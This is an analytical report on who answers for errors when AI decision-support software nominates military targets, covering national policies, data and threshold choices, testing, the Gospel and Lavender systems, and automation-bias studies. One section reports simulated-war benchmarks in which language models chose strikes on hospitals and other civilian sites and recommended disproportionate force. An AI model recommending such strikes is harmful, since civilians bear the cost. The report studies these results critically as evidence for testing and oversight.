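NATO's six principles of responsible use cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The UK Ministry of Defence says its own principles closely align with them, and reported in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. If a British unit in the coalition used an ally's model to find the warehouse, its RAISO would still have to be satisfied that the model met British policy, despite the shared principles. India has a separate framework, ETAI, for evaluating trustworthy AI in its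 armed forces.

### The stages compared

The table compares the three countries' rules. The US rows come from Directive 3000.09 and apply only to software that is part of a weapon system. "None" marks an empty cell.

| Stage | Country | Named role | Duty | Required evidence | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | US | Heads of military departments and defence agencies | Design systems so that people can exercise judgement over force | Reason for any exemption from senior review | Reviewers can reject an autonomous weapon |
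| Design | UK | Senior leaders overseeing the project | Review ethical risks and get approval at the right level | Risk assessment and record of decisions | Development stops if risks are unacceptable |
| Design | Australia | Accountable Officer, such as a design authority | Accept and control risks | Record of risks, limitations and controls | None |
| Data | US | None | Use data sources that staff can audit | None | None |
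| Data | UK | Whoever the organisation appoints | Ensure that training data are correct | Record of where data came from | None |
| Data | Australia | Accountable Officer, with no separate data role | Keep the link between inputs and outputs traceable | None | None |
| Validation | US | Heads of military departments, Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Test in realistic conditions and judge the results | Test plans for major programmes, legal review | Reviewers can refuse to field an autonomous weapon |
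| Validation | UK | Separate verification team | Check the model on data kept apart from its training data | Demonstrated performance in the intended conditions | Ministry must not adopt AI that is too risky to assure |
| Validation | Australia | Accountable Officer | Ensure robust testing | Record of risks, limitations and controls | None |
| Operational use | US | Combatant commanders | Use systems as approved, with care and lawfully | None | None |
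| Operational use | UK | Organisation's board and RAISO | Keep ethical checks in place | Annual statement of assurance | Users withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably |
| Operational use | Australia | Accountable Officer, such as a capability manager | Choose the form of human control and ensure users are trained | Record of delegations | None |
| Post-operation review | US | None for a strike | Watch for changes that call for new tests | Data on the system after fielding | None |
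| Post-operation review | UK | None for a strike | Reassess risks | None | None |
| Post-operation review | Australia | None for a strike | Hold post-incident reviews | None | None |

The last column lists consequences only for systems. Officials can withdraw a program or refuse to field a weapon, but none of the three policies sets a penalty for someone who neglects a duty. Military discipline and criminal law still apply, though a prosecutor would have to show that the neglect was an offence. Australia does list outside bodies that can question the department, including parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. They can make officials explain themselves in public, which is a large part of accountability even without a penalty.

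Responsibility has the most gaps at the data and post-operation review stages. The entry that listed the warehouse as disused shows why responsibility for data is hard to assign. The entry was probably correct when a clerk wrote it, and the database may have existed long before anyone built the model. Under the British rules, staff must keep all data that influence an AI system's output under configuration management, meaning that they control and record every change. An investigator could use those records to find out who last edited the entry, but they would not have exposed the mistake, because nobody edited the entry when the fish merchant moved in. Catching it would have required someone to check whether old entries were still accurate, and none of the three policies clearly assigns that job.

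At the review stage, the strike might not count as an "unintended engagement", which the US directive aims to prevent and defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The commander intended to bomb the warehouse but was mistaken about what it was, so the strike would arguably qualify only if the harm to the bakers counted as unacceptable collateral damage, which the definition includes. The definition suits a weapon that hits something nobody chose, but it fits poorly when a person makes a choice based on bad information from software, which is how decision support typically goes wrong. Other offices handle civilian harm, but the directive assigns nobody to trace such a strike back to the model.

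### Hand-overs

Responsibility is easily lost when a system moves from one office to another. Australia deals with this most directly, by documenting each change of Accountable Officer. In Britain, the outgoing RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper accountability arrangements, and the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using the system. US Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent transfer between named people. Under the directive, senior officials review autonomous weapons, but not semi-autonomous ones, at two points in development, and a substantial change to the algorithm, the targets or the operating environment requires a fresh review.

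These procedures track the system as a product, but a targeting cell also receives new data every day, such as satellite pictures from one agency and phone locations from another. The officer who accepted the model may have no authority over either. The limits of what each policy covers make this harder, since the CIA is outside the US directive and the Australian Signals Directorate has its own rules. An intelligence agency could pass on an outdated record without a hand-over that these policies regulate.

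### Are commanders enough?

Official policy usually holds that commanders remain responsible, whatever software they use. The White House memorandum describes an unbroken chain of command and accountability from elected leaders to the people who carry out a mission. The vetting rule in *JP 3-60* likewise leaves the risk of a strike with the commander.

There are good reasons for holding the commander responsible. The commander is the last person with the authority to refuse, and the law of war places duties on those who plan and decide on attacks. A commander who expects to answer for a strike also has reason to ask how well the software works and to reject a tool that nobody can vouch for. If several people share responsibility, each may assume that another has done the checking.

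The objection is that holding only the commander responsible leaves nobody to answer for the earlier stages. The commander can explain why he trusted the folder, but not why engineers set the threshold so low or why testers never tried the model on a port. If he acted reasonably on the information he had, an inquiry limited to his decision would clear him and then have nobody left to question. If it blamed him anyway, it would repeat the pattern Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which human operators such as pilots take the blame after control has moved to machines.

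Two of the three countries already accept much of this objection in official policy. The UK Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of how people and AI divide their tasks, partly to prevent an accountability gap. The Australian Department of Defence holds every official accountable for their own contribution. Neither has to excuse the commander, because he can answer for the attack while an engineer answers for the threshold. The engineer's duty needs a named holder and a record that an investigator can use.

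By that test, the objection applies most strongly to US policy on stand-alone decision support. A general principle makes personnel responsible for AI development, but the 2026 strategy omits it, and Directive 3000.09 may not apply to the program. Under British policy, an investigator can start with a RAISO, though that officer may have left some of the detailed roles unfilled. Australian policy should give the investigator the name of an Accountable Officer for each stage and a document recording what that officer knew about the system. That document is only as reliable as the testing behind it, because testers can miss a crucial limitation and the officer can then accept their list in good faith.

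## Who answers for the design, the data and the testing?

Before the warehouse appeared on the analyst's screen, engineers had decided what the model should look for and how strong a match it needed, clerks had filled in the records it used, and testers had approved it for use. Any of them could have made an error that the analyst had little chance of noticing. Different people had the knowledge to catch each kind of error, so an inquiry has to examine the design, the data and the tests separately.

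### What the model predicts

A model detects patterns in pictures, phone records and messages. It cannot observe that a building is a drone workshop or that a man is a fighter, so engineers must choose something measurable to stand in for what the commander wants to know. In the warehouse program, they used frequent lorry traffic at night as one sign of a workshop. Fish merchants also load at night, so the program was likely to nominate some of their warehouses even if it counted every lorry correctly.

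The examples a model learns from can have the same flaw. To train a model to recognise fighters, engineers need records of people already labelled "fighter" or "civilian". Confirmed cases are scarce, so labellers may use a proxy, such as regular phone contact with known fighters. The model then learns to find people with that contact, including fighters' mothers, landlords and doctors. A test with the same labels will not reveal the mistake, because a fighter's doctor is labelled a fighter in the test data too, and flagging her counts as correct.

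The man in the Airwars story gets his score of seven partly in this way. About 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the enemy army, he has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times. All of this could be true of a bus driver whose brother is a soldier.

A legal adviser could have helped the officials who wrote the requirement catch this error, because knowing soldiers does not make anyone a lawful target. But the lawyer may never see the instructions given to labellers, and the engineers who wrote those instructions may not know the law. Someone has to bring the lawyer and the engineers together before training starts, and in Australia this would be the job of the Accountable Officer for the design stage.

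### Old and unconnected records

Blanchard and Bruun point out that AI needs relevant, complete and accurate data to work reliably. The entry listing the warehouse as "disused" was no longer accurate, and an outdated record also played a part in the Minab strike.

Two correct records can mislead if nobody has linked them. A port authority might have licensed a fish merchant under a street address, while the target database identifies his warehouse by its coordinates. A program that cannot match the two will treat the building as empty, even though the port authority knows who rents it.

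The agency that owns the database is best placed to catch such errors because it can set a date by which staff must recheck each entry. The engineers can help by showing the age of every record behind a score, or by blocking a nomination that depends on an entry nobody has checked for a year. Without either feature, the analyst sees only the score and cannot tell that some of the data behind it is five years old.

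### How a small error rate produces many wrong flags

Suppose an army uses software to look for the 30,000 fighters in a city of 1,000,000 people. The software finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such system.

The software flags 27,000 fighters (90% of 30,000) and 19,400 civilians (2% of 970,000), so only about 58% of the 46,400 people it flags are fighters. It misses the other 3,000 fighters.

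The result is worse than a 2% error rate suggests because civilians outnumber fighters by about 32 to 1, so a small percentage of them is a large number of people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper on surveillance in general, calls this the "base-rate trap". The base rate is the share of the population that belongs to the group the software is looking for. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fighters the software finds and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then:

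share of flags that are right = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A supplier could truthfully advertise this software as almost 98% accurate, because it classifies 977,600 of the million people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate.

The share of correct flags also changes from place to place, even if the software's error rates stay the same. In a city of a million people with only 5,000 fighters, it would flag 4,500 fighters and 19,900 civilians, so about 18% of the flags would be right. If testers used a sample with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, they would find that 98% of the flags were right. They could avoid this mistake by calculating the share for the population where the army will use the software. Intelligence staff would have to estimate the number of fighters in that population and answer for the estimate.

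### Who is endangered when the threshold moves

The software gives each person a score and flags those above a threshold. With a higher threshold, it wrongly flags fewer civilians but misses more fighters. The table adds two invented settings to the example. The software flags 70% of the fighters and 0.5% of the civilians at the high threshold, and 97% of the fighters and 6% of the civilians at the low one.

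| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21,000 | 9,000 | 4,850 | 81% |
| Middle | 27,000 | 3,000 | 19,400 | 58% |
| Low | 29,100 | 900 | 58,200 | 33% |

At the low threshold, most of the danger falls on the city's civilians, while at the high one more falls on the army's own soldiers and anyone else the 9,000 missed fighters might attack. Later checks should remove many of the errors before any strike, but every wrongly flagged civilian depends on those checks.

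The number of civilians flagged for each extra fighter found also rises as the threshold is lowered. Lowering it from high to middle finds 6,000 more fighters and flags 14,550 more civilians, or about 2.4 civilians for each extra fighter. The next step down finds only 2,100 more fighters and flags 38,800 more civilians, or about 18 for each. An officer who saw only the last column of the table would miss how much worse the second trade-off is.

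Engineers can calculate these figures if they know how targets and innocent people tend to score. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* models a system that flags people who match enough items on a list of suspicious attributes. As the required number of matches rises, wrong flags fall very quickly at first. Beyond a certain point the system also starts to miss real targets, so the share of correct flags may improve more slowly or level off. Finding the best setting therefore requires data on both groups, but an army may have studied captured fighters closely and never measured how ordinary dock workers score.

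A commander or minister, with legal advice, should decide how many civilians it is acceptable to endanger in order to find one more fighter, because this is a value judgement, as the warehouse threshold was. If nobody in authority decides, everyone later in the process may mistake the engineer's default threshold for a technical fact. A headquarters that runs short of targets will also face pressure to lower the threshold. A named officer should therefore sign for it, record the reasons and approve any change. British policy already requires a responsible person for every factor that contributes to a result, and this threshold ought to count as one.

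### Testing for the place of use

Testers also verify a system, which means checking that engineers built it to its specification. The warehouse model could pass verification with excellent results on desert bases and still fail validation at a port.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software will behave as specified. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) explains that such proofs are hard to apply to AI that works with probabilities. Testers therefore rely mainly on simulations and trials, which show only partly how a system may fail. Data from one war may also be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Assaad and Dorsey's *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) adds that it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset that covers every aspect of a battlefield, where civilians come and go and the terrain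 varies. The enemy can also tamper with the data, for example by parking decoy lorries outside an empty building.

A better test of the warehouse model would have included ports, markets and depots in the region, with separate results for each. Testers could then have seen a weakness that was not visible in the overall figure. If nobody told them that the coalition meant to use the model at ports, the official who accepted it into service should have noticed that the planned conditions differed from the tested ones. A commander who moves a system to a new region has the same duty.

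Human Rights Watch believes that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and are in effect testing it in combat. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have put safeguards in place. Assaad and Dorsey also criticise rushed development, but they think established engineering practices need to be adapted to AI rather than replaced. The case for fielding systems early is that no trial reproduces a war, so some faults will show up only in use. Human Rights Watch accepts that developers can improve a system in stages, but not by testing it on real people. An army could partly meet both concerns by running the system on live data alongside its analysts, without letting anyone act on the targets it suggests.

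### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions. Some models keep learning after deployment, so Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review beforehand is no longer enough. Even if the model has stopped learning, the system changes when the supplier sends a new version, an agency adds a source of phone data, or an officer lowers the threshold. Testers can rerun the original test to see whether anything has got worse, but they also need new cases that reflect the change.

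A change in what people use the software for is the easiest to overlook. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and Assaad and Dorsey describe how operators experimented with it until they were using it for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and argue that it should trigger a new legal review. An engineer who hasn't changed the software has no reason to order new tests. The unit's commander is more likely to know that analysts have started to choose targets with a program that testers approved for sorting video, so the commander should report it.

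### Cuts to operational testing in the United States

The US office that oversees operational testing has become much smaller. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, examined the effects.

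Members of the congressional armed services committees cite many of the audit's figures in a critical letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. GAO says several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. GAO also found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. For about two months, the staff could not access the central store of test data, which a contractor managed.

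Fast-track programmes receive particularly little attention. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more.

The office judges tests only for the programmes it oversees. If a drone were not on its list, the office would not check a ranking model in the drone's control station, though the armed service would still have to test the model. A stand-alone program such as the one that nominated the warehouse might never have been on the list. The figures cover weapon programmes in general, so they do not show that any particular targeting program went into service without proper tests.

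The auditors mainly warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". An officer can hardly be held accountable for ignoring a limitation that nobody wrote down. Outsiders have also lost a source of information. In the letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the lawmakers complain that the department had removed all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026.

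In a separate audit, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. The department agreed with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, the department had acted on none of them by August 2026.

### What tests of language models have found

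Some newer decision support systems use large language models, which generate text and can propose whole plans of action. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System together with Anthropic's model Claude to identify priority targets in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Researchers have tested commercial models in simulated wars, but not the versions that armed forces use.

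*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played six fictional states for 14 turns. Each state could choose three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy and cyber operations. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as railway stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model went through 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

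All three models chose civilian targets, which breaches the principle of distinction. LLaMA-3.1 did so at least once in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, out of as many as 252 actions, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Of these averages, only those of LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed significantly from each other in statistical tests. The models chose dual-use strikes much more often, about 15 to 17 times per simulation, but such strikes can be lawful.

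The choices also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall gave each type of dual-use or civilian strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past incidents. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A tester who asked each model only one question would have missed this increase.

The experiment shows more about how the models differ than about how often any of them would recommend an unlawful strike in practice. As Drinkall acknowledges, a list on which half the actions are strikes may encourage aggression, and the experiment had no group of human officers for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three. The finding that two models behaved differently in identical conditions is still useful, because it means that an official who chooses between models is also choosing a level of risk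 to civilians.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer than Drinkall's, on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. It measured how often a model's recommendation complied with the law when a legal constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92% of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%. The models that complied less often also tended to fail to identify that a legal constraint applied. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites 27%.

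Two further results bear on the duty to validate. When the setting changed from open country or desert to a city, the quality of tactical decisions fell from 0.94 to 0.80 on a scale of 0 to 1 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.85 to 0.64 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues also compressed the small models, as engineers do to fit a model onto modest hardware. Legal compliance by one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, dropped from 31% to 7.5%. Test results for the full model would therefore be a poor guide to the compressed one, and an engineer who compresses a model after approval should send it back for testing.

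The exact scores deserve caution. Three of the tested models also served as judges, using checklists that military lawyers had written, so they were partly grading their own work. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. Its tests therefore repeat each scenario and shuffle the order of the possible answers. Testers of military systems would need to do the same, because a system that gives a lawful answer once may give an unlawful one the next time.

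### Does a weapons review cover decision support?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Autonomous weapons clearly need this review, but it is less clear whether software that only makes recommendations does. Blanchard and Bruun report that states and experts have not yet addressed the question systematically.

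According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the review should cover much of this software. It regards decision support built into a weapon platform as a "means" of warfare, and decision support that influences how forces use weapons as part of a "method". On that view, the warehouse program would need a review even if it ran on an ordinary computer at headquarters. Assaad and Dorsey also apply Article 36 to decision support. They argue the duty is probably part of customary law. If so, it would also bind states outside the protocol, such as the United States.

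A state that wanted to exclude such software from weapons review could argue that the warehouse program destroys nothing. It gives information to a commander, who must obey the law of targeting whatever the source, and lawyers do not review maps as weapons. Armed forces also use so many analytical programs, and update them so often, that reviewing them all could leave lawyers with little time to review missiles.

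The comparison with a map is weak because a map does not nominate targets. But the objection does reveal a difficulty in the ICRC's position, since almost any information can influence how forces use weapons. A workable rule might require a review when software nominates targets or estimates civilian harm, because errors in those outputs directly affect judgements about distinction and proportionality.

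A review would not prevent every misuse. Assaad and Dorsey think that Israel's Lavender and Gospel (Habsora) systems could in principle pass one, because the main problem is how forces use them and how many targets they generate. If lawyers ask only whether someone could use a program lawfully, the answer will nearly always be yes. They could instead approve it for a stated region, threshold and number of nominations per analyst, so that anyone who exceeded those limits would have to answer for it. But lawyers need good test results to set sensible limits, and those who had seen only the desert trials would have had no basis for approving the warehouse model's use at a port.

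## Does the person who approves a recommendation control the decision?

An analyst controls a decision if he or she would probably have caught a wrong recommendation, and if refusing to approve it would have stopped the attack. In the warehouse case, the signature on the target folder doesn't show that either condition was met. An investigator would ask whether the analyst could have found out about the fish merchant, and whether the coalition would have spared the building if the analyst had refused.

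Control in this sense has five requirements. The analyst needs time to study the evidence, and also needs independent information, meaning evidence not already used in the score. The program had used the lorries and the phone records, so reviewing them again would largely repeat its reasoning, whereas a call to the port authority would have added new information. The analyst also needs competence, which includes knowing the system's weak points, such as that testers had tried it only on desert bases. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, points out that operators of an opaque system may be unable to tell when its output has become unreliable.

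The analyst also needs the authority to refuse, and must not be penalized for using it. Someone whose superiors count approved targets doesn't have that authority in practice. The analyst also risks more by wrongly rejecting a target than by wrongly approving one. If the analyst rejects a strike on a real drone workshop and its drones kill airmen, everyone will know who rejected it, but an analyst who approves a strike on a fish warehouse can cite the score as justification.

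If any one of the five is lacking, the others can be useless. An analyst who can see only the score can do little with an hour, and one with 20 seconds left has little use for the port authority's number. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that US policy has neglected decision support software because officials wrongly presume that it preserves human judgement. They warn that the software's recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure.

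### Checking a thousand targets

Time is the easiest requirement to quantify. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 target nominations a day and wants a person to review every one. The number of reviewers it needs is 1,000 times the hours each review takes, divided by the hours each reviewer works a day.

| Time per target | Total work | People working 24 hours without a break | Eight-hour shifts |
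|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 | 125 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 14 | 42 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 3 or 4 | 11 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | Fewer than 1 | 1 |

A headquarters with 11 reviewers on eight-hour shifts can therefore truthfully say that a person checked every target, but the reviewers spend only about five minutes on each. To spend an hour on each target, the headquarters would need 125 reviewers or would have to cut the list to 88 targets.

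The law sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation, and the time needed varies. A trained analyst may recognise a tank in an open field at a glance, but assessing a warehouse in a port town could take days. Ukraine's Avengers platform, which analyses drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working forty hours each. Ukrainian officials say that Avengers filters information for people who still validate the targets, but The Cipher Brief asks at what point exhausted staff are no longer really validating them.

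Armed forces often adopt such software to use fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System with 20 personnel, performed comparably to a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If 20 people divided 1,000 nominations among themselves in an eight-hour shift, each nomination would get less than ten minutes of one person's time, even if they did nothing else.

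### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The best-known reports of hurried approval concern the Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Gospel mainly recommends buildings and equipment as targets, including command posts, rocket launchers and the homes of suspected militants. An analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation to the forces that would attack. Lavender reportedly marks individual people.

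Aviv Kohavi, who led Israel's armed forces until 2023, said that the targeting division using the Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, and that Israel attacked half of them. Earlier, the military had found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. The new rate was 730 times as high, so the division would have needed 730 times as many hours of checking to spend as long on each target. By early November 2023, the military said that the division had identified more than 12,000 targets in the new war, but it is unclear how many the Gospel had nominated.

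The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, reviewed the 2021 war and found that the Gospel's data lacked examples of harmless places because analysts had discarded intelligence about sites they judged not to be targets. The institute's vice president later said he hoped the military had corrected this.

The main account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the testimony with the Guardian. The officers said that at one point Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army reportedly approved the system for general use after a sample check found that 90% of its identifications were right.

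If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were on the list by mistake. The figure could be higher or lower, because the reports do not explain how the checkers decided who counted as a militant. Nobody has published how many of the men marked by mistake Israel attacked. The officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, depending on the period, so an attack based on a mistaken identification could have killed a family as well as the man.

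Abraham's article, as extracted by Longreads (2024), reports that officers could adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why it had chosen a name or examine the raw intelligence. One source described spending 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". This check could catch the system's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male teacher or baker. Reviewing all 37,000 names would take 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds per name, compared with 4,625 shifts at an hour per name.

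The same source told the Guardian that he handled dozens of targets a day. Checking 50 targets for 20 seconds each takes only 17 minutes, so the number of targets alone does not explain the haste. In an eight-hour day with no other duties, he could have spent more than nine minutes on each. Another source said that a junior militant was not worth much staff time and that the army was willing to accept the software's margin of error. On this account, the checks were short at least partly because of policy, and a faster computer or a few more analysts would not have changed that.

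The Israeli military rejects much of this. The Washington Times (2024) quotes its denial that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said its orders require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. In a response quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. In a statement to the Guardian, the military added that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

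The two accounts conflict over whether software predicted who was a militant. Their descriptions of how well analysts checked targets are easier to reconcile, because the military describes what it ordered and the officers describe what they did. The military could have required analysts to examine every target while some analysts spent 20 seconds on each.

Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote, relying on a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, that the reports of such short reviews were probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the analysts may have had more control than the officers suggested. But by setting those levels, the commanders would have made one of the most important decisions before any analyst saw a name.

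RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that nobody can fully verify the disputed claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. It still concludes that the evidence points to a use of AI that favoured speed over accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which put Israeli forces at risk of breaking the law of war. The six officers agree, which gives their account some weight, but the 90% and 20-second figures both come from the same anonymous testimony and should not be treated as measurements.

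### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can measure automation bias under controlled conditions, though in much simpler tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. The study appeared in a journal in 2024, but the survey dates from 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

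Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds per round. In most rounds they then received advice from a "team member", described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The description also said that the adviser either had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

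People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Self-confidence also mattered. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

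The curve is better evidence of how much people relied on AI than of how often AI misled them. Changing a wrong answer to a right one is a good use of the advice, but it is counted in the same way as a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn, however, interpret the curve as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues separates the two. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the survey group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

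Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that the advice misled cadets 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2% of the time.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates distrust. The cadets completed about 1,180 easy rounds. Four in nine of these should have included AI advice, or about 524, which is so close to the reported total of 516 that the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected the advice.

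The researchers suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years after the public and were better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the description called the adviser well tested. That is sensible, but it makes an operator dependent on the testers. If the warehouse model had come with a certificate based on desert trials, a well-trained analyst might have trusted it more at the port.

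A survey task leaves out most of what makes it hard to refuse a recommendation in war. Nobody dies after a wrong answer, and the participants had no superior pressing them for a decision and no target quota. They completed ten rounds in about 12 minutes, whereas an analyst may work through a night shift. The AI was also wrong about half the time. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system because they stop watching it. A targeting system that is usually right could therefore produce more automation bias than the experiments did.

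The order of events also differed. Participants identified the aircraft before they saw any advice, so they had their own judgement to defend, whereas the analyst in the warehouse case opened the folder because the program had already nominated the building. The experiments did not cover errors of omission either, in which people overlook a danger because the system has not flagged it. A targeting cell could make such an error by failing to notice the bakery across the road.

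### The approval button

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified in September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US Congress. Military Times quotes her as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. In Ukraine, AI had cut some decisions from hours to minutes.

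Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that such speed can make it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce very different outputs. An operator's experience of a hundred good recommendations may therefore be a poor guide to the next one. Chapa called for more education about AI across the armed forces and special training for targeting and intelligence units.

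The commission opened the hearing with the example of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had very little time, but he had information of his own and the authority to act on it. An analyst with more time but only a score and a still photograph might have made the wrong decision.

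The witnesses offered expert opinion and examples, which do not establish how often approval is only a formality. Mysyshyn's narrower claim about the button is hard to dispute, because a person can make the same click after an hour's study or none. Armed forces that rely on human approval as a safeguard also hold the evidence of whether it works, such as how long each review took and how many recommendations reviewers refused.

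### Using the time that software saves

The same software could also give people more control. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for urgent attention to autonomous targeting but accepts that there is a serious case for military AI, partly because it can process more information than any human team can. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Lantos Commission that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. In the warehouse case, a program could have matched the building to the fish merchant's licence. It could also check every nomination against the no-strike list.

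People also make serious mistakes when they ignore a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In 2003, by contrast, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A blanket rule to distrust the software might have helped with the Patriot but done harm on the *Vincennes*.

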